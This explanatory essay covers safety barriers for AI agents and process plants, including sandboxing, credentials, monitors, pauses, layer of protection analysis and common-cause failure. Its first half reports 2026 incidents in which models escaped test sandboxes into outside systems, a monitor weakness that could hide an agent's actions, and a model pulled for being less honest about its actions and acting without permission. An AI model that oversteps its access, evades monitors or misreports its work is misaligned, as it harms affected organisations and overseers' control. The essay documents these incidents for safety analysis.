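An AI agent is a program in which a learned component, usually a large language model, works through a task by running code, opening web pages or sending messages. Because it has no body, it does harm through a connection to another computer and permission to use that computer. Most barriers for agents therefore remove either the connection or the permission.

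The companies that build the most capable agents need these barriers even before release. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, testers reduce the safeguards that make the public version refuse, then run the test many times. In 2026, agents in several tests and training runs reached computers they should not have.

### No route out

Testers usually run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Blocking the sandbox's network connections limits where the agent can act, much as a fence limits a robot. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic set a default for tests of attacking skill in which the sandbox has no internet access and its only outside connection is to the interface through which the model runs.

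An open network connection, unlike a missing fence panel, may go unnoticed until a program uses it, so Anthropic wants the network setting verified before every evaluation. One simple check is to have a program inside the sandbox try to reach a harmless outside address, much as the fitter tries to start the locked-out truck. The test may begin only if the attempt fails. An inspector could also read the traffic records of whoever runs the surrounding network, since those records do not depend on the tester's own settings.

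An instruction to stay offline is closer to a warning sign than to a physical barrier. Anthropic still recommends including one, worded as an order ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description ("You do not have internet access"). If a misconfigured sandbox allows internet access, the description is false, but the order still applies.

The 2026 incidents involved failures of isolation:

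- *Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July.* A misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, left internet access open, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.
- *OpenAI, July.* The sandbox had a flaw that nobody knew about, and the agents' activity affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- *OpenAI, September.* A configuration error gave a research model limited internet access.

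Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. A contractor that tests models for several developers could also make the same mistake for each of them.

According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. For most evaluations, Anthropic had checked a sample of the records afterwards.

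Another safeguard at Anthropic failed unnoticed for even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Like Buncefield's high-level switch, the filters were nominally in place but not working, and a regular proof test could have revealed the fault much earlier.

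OpenAI has since added more layers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes network controls designed so that one compromised program or service cannot by itself open a route to the internet. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. It now cuts off the whole group of computers as well as each sandbox, and has teams of its strongest models look for gaps.

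### Few credentials

Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach. Within those systems, the agent's credentials (passwords or digital keys) limit what it can do. An agent that prepares invoices needs to read orders, but it does not need to release payments. If only a manager has the key that releases payments, the agent has to wait for the manager's approval.

Standing credentials are a particular weakness because they work even when no task needs them. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges in its research systems.

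An auditor can verify access restrictions by listing every account the agent can use, asking why each is necessary, and then attempting an action that should fail. The test is needed because the list shows only the permissions that somebody recorded. Credentials that expire when the task ends are safer than ones an administrator has to remember to cancel. Neither audits nor expiring credentials protect against harm done with permissions the task needs. An agent with permission to delete old records can delete the wrong ones unless someone has to approve each deletion.

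### Selected users first

A developer can release a model to a few users first, or restrict its most dangerous functions to vetted users. This limits who can misuse the model and gives the developer time to correct faults while few people are exposed to them.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in a model called Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on 1 September. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that a phased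 release to businesses began two days later.

Vetting users matters because the model does not refuse every request it should. When OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to defeat its safeguards, the model refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. The other safeguards have to stop the remaining requests, about one in 12.

Outsiders can check part of this barrier by requesting a restricted function from an ordinary account, but they need the company's records to learn whom it admitted to the restricted group and why.

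Restricting customer access does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions inside the company, but limited internal use can reveal such behaviour early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared when a few employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused their access, added monitoring and new tests, and then restored limited access.

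### Authority to stop

A rule for stopping an agent limits how long it can continue after something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely violations of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is the right default when they are unsure. However, OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before the teams are expected to pause it. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that time.

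Anthropic's new monitor for its internal cyber evaluations blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Sklet's terms, this can prevent the harmful event, while a pause after an hour can only control it. But fast blocking interrupts more legitimate work, and people who see many false alarms begin to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real warnings about flawed training environments in this way.

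A drill can show whether the authority to stop a run works. Someone starts a harmless run that breaks a known rule, without warning the staff on duty, and measures how long it continues.

Companies can also stop whole programmes of work, as both did in 2026:

| When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| April | Changes to Anthropic's environments for reinforcement learning | About a month |
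| Summer | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Start of training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

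The summer and September pauses followed incidents, so they resemble a protective stop, and their value depends on what must happen before training restarts. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. This was a demanding restart test, but OpenAI set it and judged the result. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11-day figure comes from OpenAI's statement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

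OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, before the public was exposed to it. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and sometimes went ahead without permission.

### Permission to train

A permit for the yard truck requires someone to confirm that conditions are safe before work starts. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a similar check for AI training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts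 that it will be hard to make the documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the kinds of evidence expected under the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, test the sandbox and the systems around it, and store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm, which would close much of the one-hour gap in the August rules.

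A safety case usually supports deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for training is different because the model is still changing, so evidence about its behaviour soon goes out of date. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the sandbox and the monitor, and OpenAI says it relies more heavily on both during training.

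By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. To verify this barrier, an inspector would need the dated approvals, the evidence the reviewers saw, and at least some cases in which they refused approval.

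### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check whether the other barriers are in place, though they do not restrain an agent themselves. In September Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work there.

The six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need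 its approval to publish.

Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small and too close to the industry, and would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms partly address the criticism by protecting publication, but METR still has no power over Anthropic comparable to a bank supervisor's power to order a bank to act.

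Inspection can still reveal what a company has missed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

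### Promises to pause

Many developers' safety policies are based on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy contained such a commitment for the Critical level. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI held back some of the work, then decided for itself that its new safeguards were sufficient.

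Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning concerned a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue.

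That reasoning is partly right, since one company's pause does not make its rivals' models any safer. But it would seem strange in a chemical plant, where nobody makes an emergency shutdown depend on how competitors run their plants. A pause also removes the danger from the company's own training run, whatever its rivals do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a related objection to a later Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed down too. It argues that one of them never will, so Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge.

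Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model in November without such a promise. It did so to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued.

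Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The company did mention a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, but the filing does not show what standard the company must meet before it starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the direction but considers the steps far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

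### Which measures are barriers

Only some of these measures pass Sklet's test of a direct and significant effect on accidents:

| Measure | Is it a barrier? | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| No network route out | Yes | Little without access; METR now has access at Anthropic |
| Few credentials | Yes, if the harmful step needs a key the agent lacks | Little without access |
| Selected users first | Yes, against misuse by customers | The limits on ordinary accounts |
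| Monitor that stops the agent | Yes | METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI |
| Safety review between stages | Yes, if work cannot continue without approval | Little; the reviewers belong to OpenAI or its foundation |
| Outside evaluators | No, they are a risk-influencing factor | What they publish |
| Promise to pause | Only if a stated condition forces a stop | Whether the wording has changed |

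An evaluator's approval would become a barrier if work had to wait for it. A company's promise to pause would be stronger if someone else decided whether the condition for pausing had been met.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies may use AI to develop better AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make its successors more capable, and Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. An inspector could check the waiting period against dated records of use, but would also have to decide which work counts as safety research, because Anthropic's own rule exempts it.

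## Calculating how much risk a set of barriers removes

Knowing that a measure is a barrier does not show how much protection it gives. Process engineers usually estimate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that the chemical industry developed in the 1990s. The analyst takes one cause and one accident at a time and multiplies:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

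The initiating event is whatever starts the sequence, such as a level gauge that sticks while a tank is filling. Each p is one barrier's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. If the gauge sticks once a year and the only barrier fails one time in ten, an accident happens about once in ten years. Adding a second barrier that fails one time in 100 reduces this to about once in 1,000 years.

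Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities gives the correct result only if each barrier is as likely to work when the others have failed as when they haven't. Much of the effort in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) therefore goes into deciding which barriers can be included in the formula.

### Which barriers earn credit

A barrier can be credited with reducing risk only if it is effective, independent and auditable, according to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report that a British group of regulators and fuel companies wrote after the Buncefield fire.

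An *effective* barrier can prevent the accident by itself and in time. It has to detect the danger, decide what to do and do it, so an extra level sensor with an alarm is incomplete until a person or device stops the flow. The tank in the earlier example could fill at 0.5 per cent of its capacity per second and had its trip at 92 per cent. An alarm at 88 per cent would give the operator only 8 seconds before the trip, which is too short to count the alarm as reducing the risk. Effectiveness also depends on the accident. A containment wall around a tank can hold spilled petrol, but it does not stop a cloud of petrol vapour from forming and exploding.

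An *independent* barrier shares no part, such as a sensor, valve or person, with the initiating event or another credited barrier. If an operator sends a delivery to the wrong tank, the simplest rule is to assume that the same operator will also mishandle the alarm that follows. Buncefield's three gauge alarms would have received no credit against a stuck gauge, because all three used its reading.

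A barrier is *auditable* if the company can keep checking that it performs as well as the calculation assumes. For equipment this usually means a proof test. For an operator it could mean a drill in which someone triggers the alarm and times the response.

The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, adds a limit for ordinary control systems, meaning those not built to a safety standard. Under the first edition, IEC (2003), such a system may be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10 when it serves as a barrier. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, gives the same limit under the standard's later clause numbering. The first edition also forbids analysts to assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.

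One reason for caution is that the control system often starts the accident. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, accepts the control system as a barrier only if it is not associated with the initiating event. A learned controller that runs on an ordinary control system is subject to the same limits, no matter how good its record is.

### The failure probability of a tested barrier

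A shut-off valve may go years without being needed, so counting its failures in use would take too long. Engineers instead calculate p, the probability that the valve fails when needed, from its failure rate and the time between proof tests.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every T hours finds and repairs all of them. The barrier works immediately after a test. The chance that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance rises in an almost straight line, from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand may come at any moment in between, so on average it meets a failed barrier with half the final probability:

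p = λ × T / 2

If a trip has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand, p, is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044. Testing it every four years instead raises p to 0.0175.

These figures assume that the yearly test finds every hidden failure. Suppose it finds only 90 per cent, and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years. Then p is 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.0438 = 0.0083, almost double the original 0.0044. If technicians also bypass the trip for one day a year while the tank stays in use, p rises by another 1/365, or 0.0027. The trip then fails about 11 times in 1,000 demands, two and a half times as often as the simple formula predicts.

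The formula suits barriers that have to act about once a year or less. A laser scanner that stops a robot 20 times a day has no long idle period in which a failure could go unnoticed, so engineers rate it by dangerous failures per hour instead.

### A worked example

Take a tank that a learned controller fills, like the earlier one but so large that filling takes a day. The accident to prevent is a spill that reaches a nearby river. The following values are assumed:

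- *Initiating event.* The controller or its level sensor lets the level rise too far once a year.
- *Operator.* An alarm with its own sensor alerts an operator, who has 20 minutes to stop the pump and fails to do so one time in ten.
- *Trip.* A separate safety system, with a third sensor and its own valve, has the failure rate used above and a yearly test.
- *Containment wall.* The wall fails to hold the spill one time in 100, for example because someone has left its rainwater drain open.

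The accident frequency is 1 × 0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 = 0.0000044 a year, or 4.4 accidents per million years. This means the chance of an accident in any one year is about 1 in 230,000. If the company's target is no more than 10 per million years, the tank meets it.

Small changes to the design or the maintenance can alter that verdict:

| Case | Operator | Trip | Wall | Accidents per million years |
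|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip tested every year | 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Trip tested every four years | 0.1 | 0.0175 | 0.01 | 17.5 |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor | No credit | 0.0044 | 0.01 | 44 |
| Petrol tank; the accident is a vapour explosion | 0.1 | 0.0044 | No credit | 438 |

Testing every four years saves three tests but misses the target. The longest interval that meets the target is 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. Sharing a sensor does more harm than neglecting the tests, because one fault could disable both the alarm and the trip. The analyst can then credit only one of them, and chooses the trip because it reduces risk more.

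In the last row, the analyst could multiply by further probabilities, such as the chance that the weather is calm enough for a vapour cloud to build up. These are not barriers, but they have to meet the same three conditions.

The result of 4.4 accidents per million years covers only one cause. Suppose the tank receives 50 deliveries a year, and in one delivery per 1,000 the operator opens the wrong valve and sends the liquid to a tank that is already full. That adds an initiating event with a frequency of 0.05 a year. The operator does not count as a barrier here, having caused the event, so the accident frequency from this cause is 0.05 × 0.0044 × 0.01, or 2.2 per million years. The total is then 6.6 per million years. The operator makes this mistake one-twentieth as often as the controller makes its own, but it adds half as much risk because it also removes a barrier.

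Analysts count human errors per task and equipment failures per hour. If a gauge fails 0.2 times a year and the tank is filling for a tenth of the year, only 0.02 failures a year happen during filling. This lower figure is valid only if a reliable check before each filling would reveal a gauge that had already failed. Analysts do not apply this reduction to opening the wrong valve, because an operator can make that mistake only during a delivery. A learned controller's mistakes depend on the situations it meets, so counting them per filling may be more realistic than counting them per hour.

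### Safety integrity levels

Designers often run the calculation backwards to find out how good the trip has to be. Without a trip, the first cause alone would lead to 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or 1,000 per million years. To meet the target of 10, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 100. IEC grades such requirements by safety integrity level:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
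|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A factor of 100 lies on the border between levels 1 and 2, so a careful designer would specify level 2. The trip in the example reduces the risk by a factor of about 228 when tested every year, which is within level 2. If the same equipment is tested only every four years, the factor falls to 57, which is level 1.

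If a tank needed level 3, the standard would allow a level 2 and a level 1 system to provide it together. For example, systems that fail on 0.005 and 0.05 of demands would both fail on 0.00025 of demands if they are independent. Level 4 is rare in the process industry, and under the standard, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can. Keeping a system that reliable for its whole life is very difficult, so designers should first consider a safer process or additional barriers.

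To qualify for a level, a system must have a good value of p and also meet the standard's requirements for how people specify, design, program and maintain it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows a factor of no more than 10 for instrumented protection that does not comply with the standard. With that limit applied to the trip, the accident rate in the example is 100 per million years.

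These requirements matter because λ covers only random failures, such as a worn spring or a broken wire. A programmer's mistake or a trip set at 98 per cent instead of 92 will make the barrier fail whenever the same conditions occur, and no proof test of the valve will reveal the error. IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many such systematic causes only by judgement.

### What credit a learned component can earn

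The learned controller in the example creates demands, so it affects the result through the frequency of the initiating event. The statistical rule that EASA applies to drones also applies here. Three years without a demand would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the controller causes fewer than one a year. The company would need about 34 years of failure-free operation to show that the controller matches the best figure allowed for an ordinary control system, which is one failure per 100,000 hours.

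A learned component can also help to prevent the accident, for example by comparing the level gauge with the flow through the pump and warning the operator when the gauge seems to have stuck. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes conventional alarms of this kind as useful but does not count them as a separate barrier, because they usually depend on the same operator who has to stop the filling. A learned alarm would have the same weakness.

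A stronger candidate is a camera that watches the tank's floating roof, with a learned detector that closes its own valve when the roof rises too high. If its failures are independent of one another, the same statistical rule applies, with demands in place of hours. The number of failure-free demands needed for 95 per cent confidence in a failure probability below p is:

n ≈ 3 / p

About 30 successes would support a claimed failure probability of 0.1, 300 would support 0.01, and 3,000 would support 0.001. With one real demand a year, 300 successes would take 300 years, so engineers would have to stage most of the demands.

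Those tests count as evidence only if they resemble the demands the detector will meet in service. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it feasible but very demanding to establish a failure probability of about 0.001 by direct testing. Engineers must draw the cases at random from an accurate description of actual use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. They must also show that nothing relevant will change over time.

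Suppose the camera passes 300 tests, all in daylight. Its true failure probability is 0.005 by day but 0.5 on wet nights, and one demand in ten occurs on a wet night. Its overall failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0545, over five times the figure the tests appear to support. Ten tests on wet nights would almost certainly reveal the problem, which another thousand daylight tests would miss.

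A test programme planned to allow one failure needs about 4.7/p demands instead of 3/p, so a claim of 0.01 would need about 470. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the number of tests becomes astronomical if any of them fail, which is too strong for this simple case. The 4.7/p figure applies only if the developers leave the detector unchanged, because retraining it to correct the failure restarts the count.

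Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for another n hours without one. If engineers already have 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no faults, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. A company can then start with a few copies and use each year's experience to justify the next, larger deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that this prior confidence has to come from examining the design, so the tenfold gain is not yet available for a learned component.

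It is therefore reasonable to credit the camera with a factor of at most 10, and only after representative tests. A strict version of Bloomfield and Rushby's approach would give it no credit. The size of the credit matters if a manager proposes to install the camera and test the trip only every four years. A credit of 10 reduces the calculated frequency from 17.5 to 1.75 per million years, which looks better than yearly testing without the camera, but with no credit the tank misses its target. Yearly proof tests are the safer choice because the evidence for them is much better, and the camera can still provide extra protection that is left out of the calculation.

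### Where the numbers help and where they mislead

LOPA is most useful for comparing versions of the same design. The company may not know whether the controller causes one demand a year or three, but the demand rate cancels out when two versions are compared. Testing the trip every year instead of every four years divides the accident frequency by four, and using separate sensors for the alarm and the trip divides it by ten if the operator's figure is right.

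An error in an assumption does not cancel out when the company compares the result with a fixed target. A demand rate of three a year would give 13 accidents per million years and miss the target. An operator who failed three times in ten, perhaps because of other work at the same time, would also cause a miss. The result misses the target once the operator fails more than about 23 per cent of the time, and few companies know their operators' failure rate accurately enough to rule this out. Analysts should therefore vary each assumption and show which ones could reverse the decision.

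British fuel depots provided an early test of how well companies apply the method. After Buncefield, they had to assess their overfill protection by June 2007, and a joint task group proposed LOPA as the common method. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, reported that regulators had checked a sample of these assessments and found fundamental errors. The regulator published its findings in HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The problems, as listed in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, included:

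- *Optimistic figures for people.* Analysts assumed too few human errors, and sometimes counted the benefit of one person's work twice.
- *Borrowed data.* Experience at the site did not support some of the figures. Some studies also took the chance of ignition as 0.3, a value based on offshore blowouts.
- *Missing causes.* Some assessments ignored equipment failures with a common cause.
- *Misused targets.* Some analysts applied a limit meant for all hazards together to a single event, or did not share it correctly between tanks.

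The last error is easy to make and can be large. If the target of 10 applies to a whole site with 20 tanks like the one in the example, each tank appears to pass, but the site's total is 88 per million years.

The accident also changes some probabilities. If the site's procedure requires an operator to investigate every suspected leak, the overflow brings a person into the vapour cloud. Multiplying the risk of death by the small fraction of the day when anyone is normally near the tank is then invalid.

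The formula is also accurate only if λ describes how the barrier actually fails. For Buncefield's high-level switch, an analyst could have calculated an acceptably low p from a failure rate and the test interval. But the periodic tests left the switch disabled, so its actual probability of failure was close to 1. In the tank example, a trip with p equal to 1 would raise the accident frequency from 4.4 to 1,000 per million years. To find the error, the analyst would have had to ask how a test could leave the switch unable to work, because more precise failure data would not have revealed it.

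### Tracing each challenge to a provision

Nuclear engineers have a systematic way to ask such questions. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) revises a method that the agency first published in 2005. It uses diagrams called objective trees, which connect each level of defence to the measures that support it. From top to bottom, a tree contains:

1. *The objective.* This is what the level of defence must achieve, and which physical barriers it must protect.
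2. *Safety functions.* These are the tasks that achieve the objective, such as preventing a sudden rise in reactor power.
3. *Challenges.* These are general conditions that could defeat a function, such as a change in the core that speeds up the nuclear reaction.
4. *Mechanisms.* These are the specific ways a challenge could arise. For example, a control rod, which absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction, could withdraw from the core by mistake.
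5. *Provisions.* These are the measures against each mechanism. For the control rod, they include limiting how fast it can move, monitoring its position and having a fast shutdown system.

Building a tree from the top down helps to find mechanisms that might otherwise be missed. A plant's reviewers then work from the bottom up. They check how fully the plant has implemented each provision, decide whether the provisions together prevent the mechanism, and then decide whether the function is safe from the challenge. The plant does not need every provision in the tree, because some are alternatives, but reviewers must justify each omission.

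The published set has 62 trees. Their provisions include equipment, procedures, staffing, training and safety culture, many of which would never appear as a factor in LOPA. The tank is not a nuclear plant, but a much simplified version of the same check might look like this:

| Level | Mechanism | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The level gauge sticks during filling | Gauge maintenance; comparison with a second gauge |
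| 2 | The operator is busy when the alarm sounds | No other duties during the last hour of filling |
| 3 | A proof test leaves the trip disabled | A lock on the test lever; a second person checks it |
| 4 | Someone leaves the drain in the containment wall open | A lock on the drain valve; a check before each filling |
| 5 | Nobody warns people downstream | An agreed warning procedure; regular exercises |

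The third row covers the fault at Buncefield. A reviewer who asked about the lock would have learned that the switch needed one, but only if somebody had put the mechanism in the tree. No method can guarantee that a mechanism will be included. The IAEA draws its lists from safety standards, experience and expert judgement.

Some provisions support several levels at once. Of the 53 safety principles behind the trees, 26 apply to Levels 1 to 4, including the one on maintenance, testing and inspection. A poor maintenance department could therefore weaken all four levels together. The trees help reviewers notice such links but do not measure them. Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017) called measures of the dependence between levels essential, but the 2024 revision still provides no numbers.

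The method also does not rank the provisions or set strict criteria for when a plant has done enough, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same plant. The IAEA suggests that teams can support these judgements with a probabilistic safety analysis, a much larger calculation of accident frequencies. The method does not cover the side effects of adding provisions. If a company fitted a second trip valve to the tank to fill a gap in its tree, the valve could close by mistake and send a surge of pressure back along the pipeline, so the company would have to assess that new hazard separately.

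## Why barriers fail together

The IAEA's objective trees show that one poor maintenance department could weaken four levels of defence at once. When two or more barriers fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The cause may be a flat battery shared by the gate switch and the scanner in the freight yard, a technician who miscalibrates every sensor on the same afternoon, or a flood. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities ignores shared causes, so the result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

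### The beta factor

The simplest correction uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other barriers. If each of two barriers fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.000081 from separate failures that coincide, or about 0.00108. This is about 11 times the figure of 0.0001 for independent barriers, and almost all of it comes from shared causes.

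| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three barriers. Under that assumption, a third barrier of the same kind adds almost nothing at 10 per cent, so the company would do better to spend the money removing shared causes.

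Few companies know their β. *Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026), an independent researcher's preprint that no journal has reviewed, estimates it from public descriptions of about 30 robots and similar machines whose makers claim redundant safety systems. Most of the estimates are above 5 per cent. Where the redundant channels are only separate programs on the same operating system, the estimate approaches 100 per cent for faults in that system. The estimates come from judging designs rather than counting failures, so the exact values deserve little trust. That uncertainty does not affect the preprint's main point, which is that nobody can check a claim of redundancy unless the maker discloses how much the channels have in common.

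### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two barriers can fail together even if they share no parts. When separate teams write programs for the same task, their mistakes are usually less independent than engineers in the 1980s hoped. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Their model starts with all the programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. θ(x) is therefore a measure of how difficult the input is. If a company picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

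P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule gives only the first term and omits the variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the rule never overstates the risk in this model. It is exact only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, even independently chosen programs fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities.

Suppose 90 per cent of cases are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 10 per cent are hard, with a failure probability of 0.1. One program fails in 0.0109 of all cases. If two programs failed independently across all cases, both would fail about once in 8,400 cases, but they both fail once in 1,000, about 8 times as often. Nearly all the joint failures happen in the hard cases, where the second program fails one time in ten. Three programs all fail 77 times as often as they would if their failures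 were independent.

A further problem with voting is that the majority can be wrong. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a particular input wrong, a majority vote among three programs fails on it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single program. Two barriers that can each stop the machine on their own avoid this problem, but they cause more unnecessary stops.

Test schedules can also make barriers fail together. A barrier whose failures stay hidden until a proof test is least reliable just before that test. If technicians test two such barriers on the same day, both are least reliable at the same time, and the chance that both fail is a third higher than the product of their average failure probabilities.

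### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input for methods A and B, then:

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that defeat one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independent barriers would.

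Suppose a camera fails to detect a person one time in ten at night, a laser scanner fails one time in ten in fog, and each fails one time in 1,000 otherwise. If a tenth of demands occur at night, a tenth occur in fog and no night is foggy, both devices fail together about once in 48,000 demands. The product rule, which multiplies their average failure rates, would give once in 8,400. But if 2 per cent of demands occur on foggy nights, both fail about once in 4,600 demands, which is more often than the product rule predicts. Engineers therefore need to know how often the bad conditions for each device coincide, as well as how well each device works on average.

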